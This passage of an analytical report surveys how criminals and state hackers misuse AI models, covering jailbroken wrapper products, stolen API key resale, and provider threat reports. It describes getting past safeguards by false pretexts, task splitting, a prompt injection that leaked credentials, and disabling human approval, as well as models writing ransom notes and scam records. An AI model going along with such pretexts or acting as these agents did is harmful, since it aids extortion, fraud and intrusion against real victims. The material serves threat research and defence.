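Xanthorox is a recent and more ambitious wrapper. Its seller advertised a custom-built, private AI that ran on the seller's own machines and could write malware, ransomware and phishing material. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini, which the seller had connected through four free open-source tools. Google's investigators describe the commercial models as jailbroken. They shut down the accounts they could link to Xanthorox and concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models. That conclusion favors Google, because it implies that Gemini is better than what criminals can build, but it fits the evidence found since 2023.

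Xanthorox's customers paid for a private system, but at least some of their requests went to companies that monitor for misuse and ban people for it. They may have cared more about privacy than about quality.

Jailbreaks also became harder to sell. Hughes and colleagues found that interest in criminal models had declined since early 2024, and that forum members talked instead about jailbreaking mainstream ones. From late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. By 2026 the methods were becoming more elaborate. Some people turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model's files don't change, but they found these models slower and less useful. Many also said that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused less than American ones.

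### Why buyers are often cheated

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. The sellers promised on their websites to email access as soon as the payment cleared, but the researchers received nothing from any of them. Other WormGPT customers also reported paying and receiving nothing. The seller of a fourth product, DarkBERT, turned the researchers away after they asked how well it performed.

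A cheated buyer can do very little, because the seller is anonymous, the payment is in cryptocurrency and the buyer can hardly go to the police. Reviews didn't help much either, though they keep sellers fairly honest on ordinary shopping sites. Lin and colleagues found no reports of fraud on the pages where the services were for sale, although people were complaining about four of the services elsewhere on the forums. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up. WormGPT's shop was still online that June, long after the product had closed.

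Even a buyer who gets a working product can't easily tell whether it runs on a custom-built model or an ordinary commercial one, because the chat window looks the same. Lin's team needed special software to tell some of them apart. The people most likely to pay are probably also the least able to judge, since someone who can write or find a jailbreak has little reason to buy one. In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues studied, customers argued with sellers about quality and worried that the services were logging what they typed.

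Scammers exploit the demand for AI access. Hughes and colleagues report a notable increase in scams on the forums since January 2026, most of them fake offers of access to Claude or of upgrades to its most expensive subscription.

### What forum members say, and what they do

Hughes and colleagues work at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and the universities of Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They searched the centre's archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts for AI-related words, and kept 97,895 discussion threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic. Two researchers then read 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the data to July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

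The researchers chose 600 of the 3,203 threads at random, half of them spread across the topics. These threads showed what most members were doing. The researchers used a language model to pick out the other 2,603, which seemed to be about getting AI to write code. They warn that this second group would have been "wholly misleading" as a picture of the forums, because it consisted of long, detailed conversations about a fairly rare activity.

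Members were enthusiastic about criminal AI models but showed little sign of using them for much. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted excitedly when a model would discuss crime, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers called the tools unhelpful. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners learning from these models or building working tools with them. When people posted malware they had made with AI, more experienced members often mocked it.

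Ordinary chatbots were more useful. Members who could already program used them to find errors and write routine code, often for their day jobs or hobbies, which needs no jailbreak. From January 2026, members widely adopted Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful out of it.

This conclusion rests partly on what is missing from the forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had transformed hacking, someone there would be selling the method, or at least boasting about it. That is a reasonable expectation of people who advertise for a living, but less so of a competent group with nothing to sell, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't see private or invitation-only groups. They also report, with some surprise, that providers' safeguards work, because even a safeguard that people can get past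 slows criminals down and makes it harder to operate on a large scale. This finding is more persuasive because they are sceptical of the AI industry.

Dupont and colleagues reached similar results from a much smaller sample. The forum members they studied were curious about AI and tried to jailbreak or adapt mainstream tools, but seldom succeeded with custom-made criminal ones. The data came from a commercial threat-intelligence platform, and one of the three authors works for the security firm Flare.

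Security firms and journalists often rely on a simpler measure, the number of times forum members mention AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) shows how little such a count can prove. The researchers collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network where people discuss fraud and hacking. The monthly number of posts and comments that mentioned AI rose twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but they made up only 0.30% of the total from 2018 to January 2026. A security firm could truthfully report the twentyfold rise without mentioning how small the share was.

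AI came up most in the hacking community, where 1.04% of posts and comments mentioned it. In the two communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money, the researchers found eight mentions in total. The paper still leans towards the more dramatic reading, describing AI as saturating the communities where people share knowledge.

They also found 109 matches for WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar names, and concluded that such tools have "a measurable presence" in the fraud trade. But a match could be an advertisement, a complaint from someone who never received the product, or a link to a news story. In Hughes and colleagues' far larger archive, WormGPT never came up in 25 or more threads at a time.

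Low counts can mislead too. A fraudster who has ChatGPT tidy up his emails has no particular reason to mention it on a forum.

### How stolen access reaches a buyer

API keys, which let a stranger run a model at the owner's expense, most often leak through carelessness. Anthropic reports that customers leave them in public code on GitHub, in the installation files of phone apps, and in websites and chatbots. Google found that attackers also regularly harvest keys from badly secured installations of One API and New API, two tools popular with people whose countries censor the internet. Some installations still had their default passwords. Thieves also take keys from companies they have hacked and people whose computers they have infected.

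Next, thieves test the keys they have found, because an owner may have cancelled a key or set a low spending limit. They can use the working keys themselves or sell them to brokers, who often supply unauthorised resellers. A reseller combines many keys and login sessions into one cheap service. When a key runs out or its owner cancels it, the reseller switches to another, and customers may not notice.

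According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen key, use it for free computing, and hide their identity with it, because the provider's records show the rightful owner's name. Hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2026 used stolen keys for computing and cover, one of them for a month. Later buyers have more ordinary motives. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in accounts among forum members who keep reaching their usage limits and want a premium subscription for less. Other members want help getting round a ban. Some resellers serve people whom a provider won't, as the biologists' platform did after Anthropic closed its operator's accounts.

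None of these buyers has bought a jailbreak unless the reseller has added one.

Some resellers steal from their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021 sold what it said was discounted access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also had customers install software that stole their Anthropic login details, then sold those details to other resellers.

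Another operation refined the method by setting up websites that offered cheap access to several leading models and persuading visitors to download fake versions of popular AI programs, including Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The fake programs stayed on victims' computers and copied every new login, so the thieves regained access even after a victim reset a password.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked AI companies directly. It had previously attacked hotel-booking and payment companies, in one case taking about 26 gigabytes of data and trying to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. In 2026 it attacked an AI company that ran an automated system for testing models. The group planted instructions in material the system would read (a prompt injection), which made the system reveal the credentials it held, including the company's keys for models from several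 providers. The group then switched its own work to the stolen keys and used them to continue attacking the company and other targets.

It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. Anthropic also says the thieves took keys only from customers and never broke into Anthropic's own systems. A company would want to stress that point, and no outsider has checked it.

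### Storm-2139

In one well-documented case, a group allegedly sold stolen access to AI models together with a way around their safeguards. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* recounts that in late July 2024, Microsoft discovered people were using its customers' keys to produce forbidden content. It concluded that they had collected the keys from public websites. That December, it filed suit in a Virginia court against ten people it could not yet identify.

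Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025) names four alleged developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. SC Media UK's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global GenAI Cybercrime Network* mentions two more in the United States.

Information Security Buzz, a trade publication, says the group had creators who wrote the tools, providers who distributed them and users who generated the images. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* says the developers designed the tools specifically to get past the safeguards of Microsoft's service and other services. It accuses the group of producing misogynistic images and other sexual material, including intimate pictures of celebrities who had not consented. The company based its claims on laws against computer intrusion, breaking digital locks and misusing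 trademarks.

These are one side's allegations in a civil case. If they are true, a person with no technical skill could make such pictures using one person's jailbreak and another person's stolen key, and a Microsoft customer who knew nothing about it would get the bill.

The same combination appeared in reports from 2024 of people hijacking cloud accounts to run sexual chatbots. Running these chatbots on a legitimate account is expensive, because every message costs money, and the provider might close the account if it noticed the content.

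### Jailbreaks or cheap access?

Nobody has measured how much criminals spend on jailbreaks and how much on access to models, and wrappers such as Xanthorox sell the two together. Judging by the products on sale, access probably now accounts for more of the spending.

A jailbreak prompt is hard to charge for because anyone who has it can copy it. CodeGPT and MakerGPT cost a few forum tokens, EscapeGPT had a free near-equivalent, and forum members still ask for jailbreaks and share them with each other. Sellers can keep charging for access to a model, and thieves have a reason to keep stealing it, because every message costs somebody money and a key that one person has used up is useless to the next.

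Many buyers also don't seem to want anything the model would refuse. GTG-50021's customers believed they were buying ordinary Claude, with its safeguards, at a discount. The forum members who trade accounts mostly want more use for less money, and most of the coding they describe is routine. GTG-50020 wanted free computing, keys and a stronger model.

Sexual imagery is the clearest exception. Mainstream providers refuse to make much of it, and many of the people who want it could not get past the safeguards themselves. In 2023, a seller on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied charged $1 for each faked nude picture of a real woman. The researchers suggest tracking such prices to measure how well safeguards work, since nobody would pay for a picture they could make for free. A similar business may develop in other areas because current jailbreaks soon stop working, and customers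 might pay a subscription to someone who replaces each one as it fails.

The evidence may overstate how much of the trade is in stolen access. Much of the evidence about stolen access comes from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which hear about it when customers find charges they don't recognise. These companies would have no record of purchases from a seller who runs an altered open-weight model on his own hardware.

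## What have AI companies found about hackers who misuse their models?

Forum posts come mostly from people who talk about hacking, but AI companies can also see requests from active hackers, because every request to a commercial model goes to the company's servers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published many such cases since January 2025. In the earliest ones, hackers pasted in public jailbreaks and the model refused. By late 2026, some hackers were using agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to target dozens of organisations. The companies often don't report whether these hackers needed to get past the safeguards, or how they did it.

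### Hackers who wanted advice

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, reviewed how state-backed groups and criminals had used its Gemini models. Most used them for routine tasks such as researching organisations, translating messages and fixing code. Google saw only a handful of attempts to jailbreak Gemini, and they were basic. People copied public jailbreak prompts and changed the ending to ask for something like ransomware, and Gemini refused. One user pasted in a public jailbreak, asked for a program that floods a website with traffic, and gave up when Gemini declined.

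Google concluded that AI was making hackers more productive without giving them new abilities. Its report is rare direct evidence that real attackers copy published jailbreaks, and the copied jailbreaks failed. However, copied jailbreaks are the easiest to notice, because a provider can match them with the public versions. A hacker who got an answer by inventing an innocent reason for the request would have looked like any other programmer, so Google probably saw more of the failures than the successes.

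OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its October 2025 threat report. It said hackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster, and that its models had given them no new offensive capability. In one case, Russian-speaking criminals used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware for controlling other people's computers and stealing passwords. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the criminals used task splitting, asking for pieces of code that each had innocent uses. They got the pieces, but they had to know which ones to ask for and how to fit them together, so a complete beginner would have gained much less.

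A month later, Google reported that a China-linked hacker had got help from Gemini by lying about what it was for. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, the hacker said the request was for a capture-the-flag competition, in which entrants break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and Gemini gave advice on exploiting software. The hacker began later requests with the same claim and got help with phishing and web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server.

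An Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST got some coding help from Gemini by posing as university students. But one of the scripts it pasted into Gemini contained the address of its control server, which helped Google disrupt the group.

Neither pretext required technical skill or knowledge of jailbreak research. They work because students and contestants do ask these questions, and a model that refused to answer them all would be of little use for teaching security. Google disabled the accounts it found and used the cases to strengthen its classifiers and the model itself, but even a better classifier has to distinguish real students from people posing as them.

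### Hackers who had the model do the work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude in a campaign of data theft and extortion. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer and acts on the results. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through victims' networks and copied their files. It also disguised the criminal's malware as ordinary Microsoft programs.

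Claude then read the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and tailored the ransom notes accordingly. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with deadlines of two or three days. Anthropic doesn't say how many victims paid.

The criminal got around refusals by writing a cover story into a settings file that Claude Code read in every session. In the file, the criminal claimed to be a security tester with official contracts and listed preferred methods of attack. This meant the criminal didn't have to think of a new pretext for each request. The list suggests that the criminal already knew how to hack, although Anthropic emphasises how much one person achieved with AI.

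Companies do hire testers to break into their networks, so the story could explain most of the requests, but not the ransom notes. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude wrote those. Claude may have been less likely to refuse late in a long session in which it had already acted on the story, but that is a guess. Afterwards Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

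In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more elaborate campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group wanted intelligence from about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs, handed these to copies of Claude and collected the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

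GTG-1002's operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked routine. The Russian-speaking criminals OpenAI described had to put the pieces together by hand, but GTG-1002's software did this automatically. The operators still had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces that outsiders could use to look for the attack on their own networks.

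OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring different things, which is why these cases seem to contradict OpenAI's finding of no new capability. OpenAI asked whether hackers could do something no hacker had done before. Anthropic's cases are mainly about how much work one person can do. Thieves have long stolen files and demanded money, but one person could not normally do it to 17 organisations in a month.

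### Google's cases from May 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that hackers still used AI mostly for research and solving technical problems, as other users do. It also described several more ambitious projects.

A China-linked group, UNC2814, wanted to find flaws in the software of home routers and in a file-transfer system. The group told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or a specialist in such devices, and described a made-up research project. Google calls this "persona-driven jailbreaking". The term may overstate what happened, because many honest users also give a model an expert role, hoping for better answers. Google doesn't say whether Gemini had refused a plainer request, or whether the group found any flaws.

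APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code. Google says this gave the group a stock of exploits that would have been impractical to manage without AI. Google does not mention the group using a pretext. Other hackers sought better answers by experimenting with a public add-on for Claude. It contains records of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities, which were meant to make the model examine code more like an expert. Google does not indicate that refusals were hindering them.

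In the same report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed a hacker had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Several prominent criminal groups had planned to use the exploit in a mass attack. It let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's script, which was laid out like a textbook example and included a made-up severity score. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack. Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini but couldn't say which model they had used, so the safeguards they faced are unknown.

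Malware can also have a pretext built into its prompts. PROMPTSPY, a program that spies on Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the victim's screen and gets back instructions on where to tap. Its prompt gives Gemini a harmless role to get past the safety filters, but the request that follows is mainly about the position of buttons, which a model would be unlikely to refuse even without the role. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

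### Anthropic's cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, the hackers had Claude carry out or coordinate attacks rather than answer questions about them. The hackers ranged from a suspected state service to one person with a political grudge.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, seeking information about Ukraine, its allies and the makers of military drones. Anthropic says its findings agree with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

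The group used AI at every stage, but its most worrying project was a set of agents that monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. Defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attacker has to build a replacement. In this case the agents did the rebuilding, and the group's staff mostly just adjusted the agents' instructions.

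The group copied email from at least eight organisations, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' connections, and offered the guests malware. The hackers were already skilled. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused any of their requests or, if it did, how the hackers responded.

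Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, China. Two of its members were undergraduates at a school of computing and communication. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The group targeted about fifty organisations and ran several projects at once. One used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, called zero-days. The agents took the software apart, guessed where it might be weak, wrote code to exploit the weakness and tested the code on a laboratory copy, repeating these steps until something worked. In a single month, one of these projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. In its own laboratory, the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product. Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule,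 collecting public military and government documents from the web.

The group's break-ins were less impressive than its research. It stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-East Asia. Yet Anthropic also says that the members aimed all their hands-on hacking at victims in China, which is odd for a foreign espionage service. Some of it might have been practice, or work to impress an employer. The members were trained students, not beginners. Anthropic again doesn't say how they dealt with refusals.

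GTG-50014 is a label for several criminals who wanted money and appear to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. One of them, a French speaker, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside. This person used those credentials, and others from GitHub, to break into most of their confirmed victims' systems.

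The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Another used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud account in about three hours. One also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had extorted.

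According to Anthropic, the affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the rest, without necessarily understanding the systems they were in. Their own security was uneven. The French-speaking member exposed the address of one of their servers and several of their passwords. After one theft, the affiliates ran their work on a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how the affiliates dealt with any refusals.

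GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. This person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, including lists of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. They also wrote, with Claude's help, an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

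The hacktivist then built a search engine for the stolen data, added tens of millions of rows from older breaches, and put it on the dark web so that visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic presents this as AI raising a low-level activist to the standard of a state-backed team. The result supports that claim, but the report doesn't describe what the person could do before using Claude.

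The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which the hackers rotated so that their requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Rotation also makes bans less effective, because the thief still has other keys after one account is closed. Anthropic's description of the campaign covers this part of the problem well, but doesn't cover refusal training or classifiers.

### From six hours to no human at all

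In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published *From Prompting to Autonomy*. Its main example is a criminal who had taken over an organisation's cloud account. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the criminal gave a coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and used it to build and launch a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. AI agents managed the scans, fixed their own errors, changed internet addresses as they went, and collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. CyberInsider doesn't name the criminal, but SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the theft to a group called TeamPCP. Neither article mentions refusals.

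State-backed groups weren't necessarily more advanced in their use of AI than other hackers. A China-linked group tried to build an agent that would study a target and choose its own next step, but CyberInsider reports that it never got past development. The Chinese, Iranian and North Korean users listed by SecurityWeek mostly used AI for familiar tasks, such as researching targets, translating messages and fixing code.

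TeamPCP also tried to exploit the safeguards in AI security scanners. According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI's safety guardrails against it*, the group hid text about biological and nuclear weapons in its malware so that the scanners would refuse to examine the file. CTech doesn't say whether this worked on any scanner.

Google said in the September report that it had not yet seen hackers run a fully automatic attack on real targets, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, published ten weeks later on 16 November 2026, describes a system used for such an attack. Google's investigators named the system exploit_agent and found it on a server that its operator had left exposed.

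The system watches for security updates to popular web software. It compares the code before and after each update, infers what flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it without approval. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google described the hackers as Russian-speaking because of Russian comments in the code, and did not name a group or a state. Data from victims suggested that the hackers targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education.

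One of the comments is an instruction to enter the API keys "right here, not in the chat", according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. It reads as if a chatbot wrote the file for its user. If so, the operator may have had little programming skill, but one comment is weak evidence of that.

The system used both leading commercial models and models running on the operator's own machines. No provider monitors the local models, so the operator could have sent them whatever the commercial models refused, but it is unclear whether this happened. Neither Otto nor Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, discusses safeguards. Matthews notes that Google hasn't disclosed how many organisations the system broke into, that some AI-written exploits failed, and that such tools leave traces that defenders can recognise.

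### Cases that outsiders documented

Most of this evidence comes from companies describing misuse of their own products, so cases from other investigators are valuable. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, got an unusually good view of one attacker. The attacker's agent had mistakenly started a file server in its home folder, which exposed its tools, settings and session logs to anyone who looked.

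The attacker used a program called Hermes Agent, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to plan the attacks. The agent looked for weaknesses, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on targets. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* appears to describe the same case. After receiving a message on Telegram, the agent attacked one kind of software but failed because the target's settings didn't match. It then researched more valuable targets and switched to another kind of software. When the agent ran into strong login protections, the attacker went back to conventional manual methods.

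Deepwatch says the attacker sent traffic through an intermediary service and switched off the requirement for human approval, to hide their origin and get past the models' safety training. This explanation is puzzling, because neither step should make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, unless the intermediary added something of its own. An intermediary hides who is asking, and switching off approval only lets the agent act without checking with its owner.

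In another case, Riley reports that GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet attacks, tracked a campaign against PaperCut's print-management software. The campaign began four days after two flaws in the software became public, and it hit hundreds of organisations. Investigators believe the attackers used language models to write their exploits. But security researchers, including some at the firm Huntress, had used models to write working exploits within a day. Attackers may not need a jailbreak if defenders can get the same help by asking for it.

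A Microsoft report also partly supports Anthropic's account of GTG-20006. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests. That makes the reported break-ins more credible, but it doesn't confirm how much of the work Claude did.

### How hackers dealt with refusals

The table gives the cases in roughly the order in which the companies published them.

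| Actor | Aim | Prior skill | How they handled safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini users, January 2025 | Malware and attack code | Apparently low | Copied public jailbreaks | Refusals |
| GTG-2002 | Extortion | Unclear, but supplied own methods | Posed as an authorised tester | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Russian-speaking criminals, October 2025 | Malware | Enough to assemble code | Task splitting | Useful pieces of code |
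| China-linked hacker, November 2025 | Advice on exploits and phishing | Not stated | Posed as a contest entrant | Got the advice |
| MUDDYCOAST | Coding help | State-backed group | Posed as students | Got help, but exposed its own server |
| GTG-1002 | Espionage | High | Posed as a security firm; task splitting | Broke into a handful of about 30 targets |
| UNC2814 | Flaws in routers and other systems | State-backed group | Expert role and invented project | Not stated |
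| APT45 | A stock of exploits | State-backed group | Not stated | Larger stock of exploits |
| Criminals with a zero-day | Mass attack | Established criminals | Unknown, as is the model | Google may have prevented it |
| GTG-20006 | Espionage | High | Not stated | Email from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage and new flaws | Trained students | Not stated | Several break-ins and new flaws |
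| GTG-50014 | Extortion | Mixed | Not stated; used stolen keys | Very large data thefts |
| GTG-50029 | Exposing political opponents | Unclear | Not stated; used stolen keys | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Six-hour password thief | Passwords to use or sell | Not stated | Not mentioned by CyberInsider or SecurityWeek | Thousands of credentials |
| Operator of exploit_agent | Automatic break-ins | Unclear | Not mentioned by Otto or Matthews | Unknown number of victims |
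| Hermes Agent user | Break-ins | Able to continue by hand | Intermediary service, no human approval | Agent met login barriers |

The people who copied public jailbreaks are the only ones in the table whom a model's refusals are known to have stopped. In nearly all the later accounts that explain what worked, the hackers simply lied about who they were, and sometimes they also split the task into pieces. Elaborate jailbreaks may still play a part, since the accounts of the largest campaigns in 2026 don't cover the subject.

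Anthropic may have left it out to keep others from copying the methods, although it described the hackers' 2025 cover stories in general terms. It also has little to gain from explaining how its safeguards failed. A more innocent possibility is that Claude seldom refused, since much of the work in these campaigns was reading code, writing scripts and sorting files, which programmers routinely ask for. Missing records are a less likely reason, because the propaganda cases in Anthropic's report do mention requests that Claude refused.

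### What changed between early 2025 and late 2026

The largest change is in how much of an attack the model carries out. In January 2025, Google described people who asked a chatbot for help. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still wrote mainly about gains in productivity. By November 2026, it had found a system that could start with a software update and carry out a break-in on its own.

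The attacks are mostly familiar. Matthews reports that John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Anthropic also says that none of its hacking cases depended on an entirely new technique. OpenAI's judgement of October 2025 is therefore still fairly accurate about methods. But it is less reassuring than it sounded, because hackers can now use the old methods on far more victims, and GTG-10007 and the criminals in Google's May report used AI to find previously unknown flaws.

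Google's counts suggest that hackers are exploiting such flaws more often. Otto reports that they exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These figures cover all hackers, whether or not they used AI, and defenders may have become better at detecting attacks. A single month is also weak evidence of a trend.

Hackers' methods for getting around refusals have changed much less. The hacker behind GTG-2002 claimed to be a security tester in 2025, and UNC2814 made up a security audit in 2026. Providers have had time to learn to recognize this pretext, but they can't simply block every request that uses it, because some of their customers are real testers and auditors. For its strongest models, Anthropic has responded by blocking more requests and verifying the people who need access.

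The hackers in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on Claude Fable or Mythos, and that safeguards greatly reduce those models' ability to do harm. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the public had Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and Mythos 5 was never on general release. Some of the campaigns, including the hacktivist's, began before Fable 5 existed.

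## Who misuses AI for scams, propaganda, surveillance and weapons?

Whether someone needs a jailbreak depends largely on what they want from the model. A model will usually write a scammer's friendly message in good Indonesian or a propagandist's article about a mining deal, because honest people ask for the same things every day. Someone who wants spying software or guidance code for a rocket has more to hide, and biologists who work on dangerous viruses face some of the strictest safeguards. Providers also write more about refusals in these cases than in their hacking cases, so their reports show what some people did after a model refused.

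### Scams

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam operation, very likely in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, which they aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist, which sent each man on to Telegram. There, human workers and automated replies kept him talking until a "mentor" pressed him to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers blocked him once he had paid as much as he could.

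The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, helped update the website and analysed the accounts. A few workers openly gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest that they took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

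A second Cambodian operation posed as at least six law firms that recover money for fraud victims, so its targets had already lost money to fraud. The scammers mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages, or to write replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

OpenAI doesn't report a refusal in either case. That is unsurprising for the translations, but harder to explain for the membership card and for the dating scammers' daily reports, in which ChatGPT listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final demand. According to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat-intelligence engineering team, told reporters in October 2025 that its models had refused whenever requests became clearly malicious. He was talking about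 an earlier set of cases, but the card and the daily reports suggest that the models don't refuse that reliably, at least with fraud.

A single conversation may contain little evidence of a scam. The Chinese dating-app studio's invented singles talked to at least 25,000 people, but Anthropic says no one conversation revealed the deception or how the apps made money. The studio mixed roughly one real person with every three invented ones, and paid the real people to make the video calls that Claude couldn't. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model made the portraits, so each provider saw only part of the fraud.

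OpenAI says it looks for patterns in an actor's behaviour rather than judging each exchange alone. Bans don't seem to discourage the scam industry much. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* described another network, in the Cambodian town of Poipet, that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls.

### Propaganda

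A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran one of the largest propaganda operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. It used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. It signed the articles with the names of invented journalists and promoted them through more than 300 fake accounts on X.

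Anthropic reports no refusals. Rewriting a news story with a political slant is a normal request, and most of the deception was in the bylines and the fake accounts. The agency seems to have worked for whoever paid, and Anthropic found signs that at least one customer had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Few real people appear to have read the articles.

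OpenAI found a similar division of labour in its February 2026 cases. A user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles praising Russia and criticising Ukraine and the West. Many of them appeared on African news websites under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. Another operation produced comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Some of its users wrote openly about managing fake accounts, and one asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for each account to post 20 times a day. OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT responded.

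Other requests look even more ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to run fake personas criticising the United States. Their operators asked it to write posts, but also to pull usernames out of text, add links and format data for spreadsheets.

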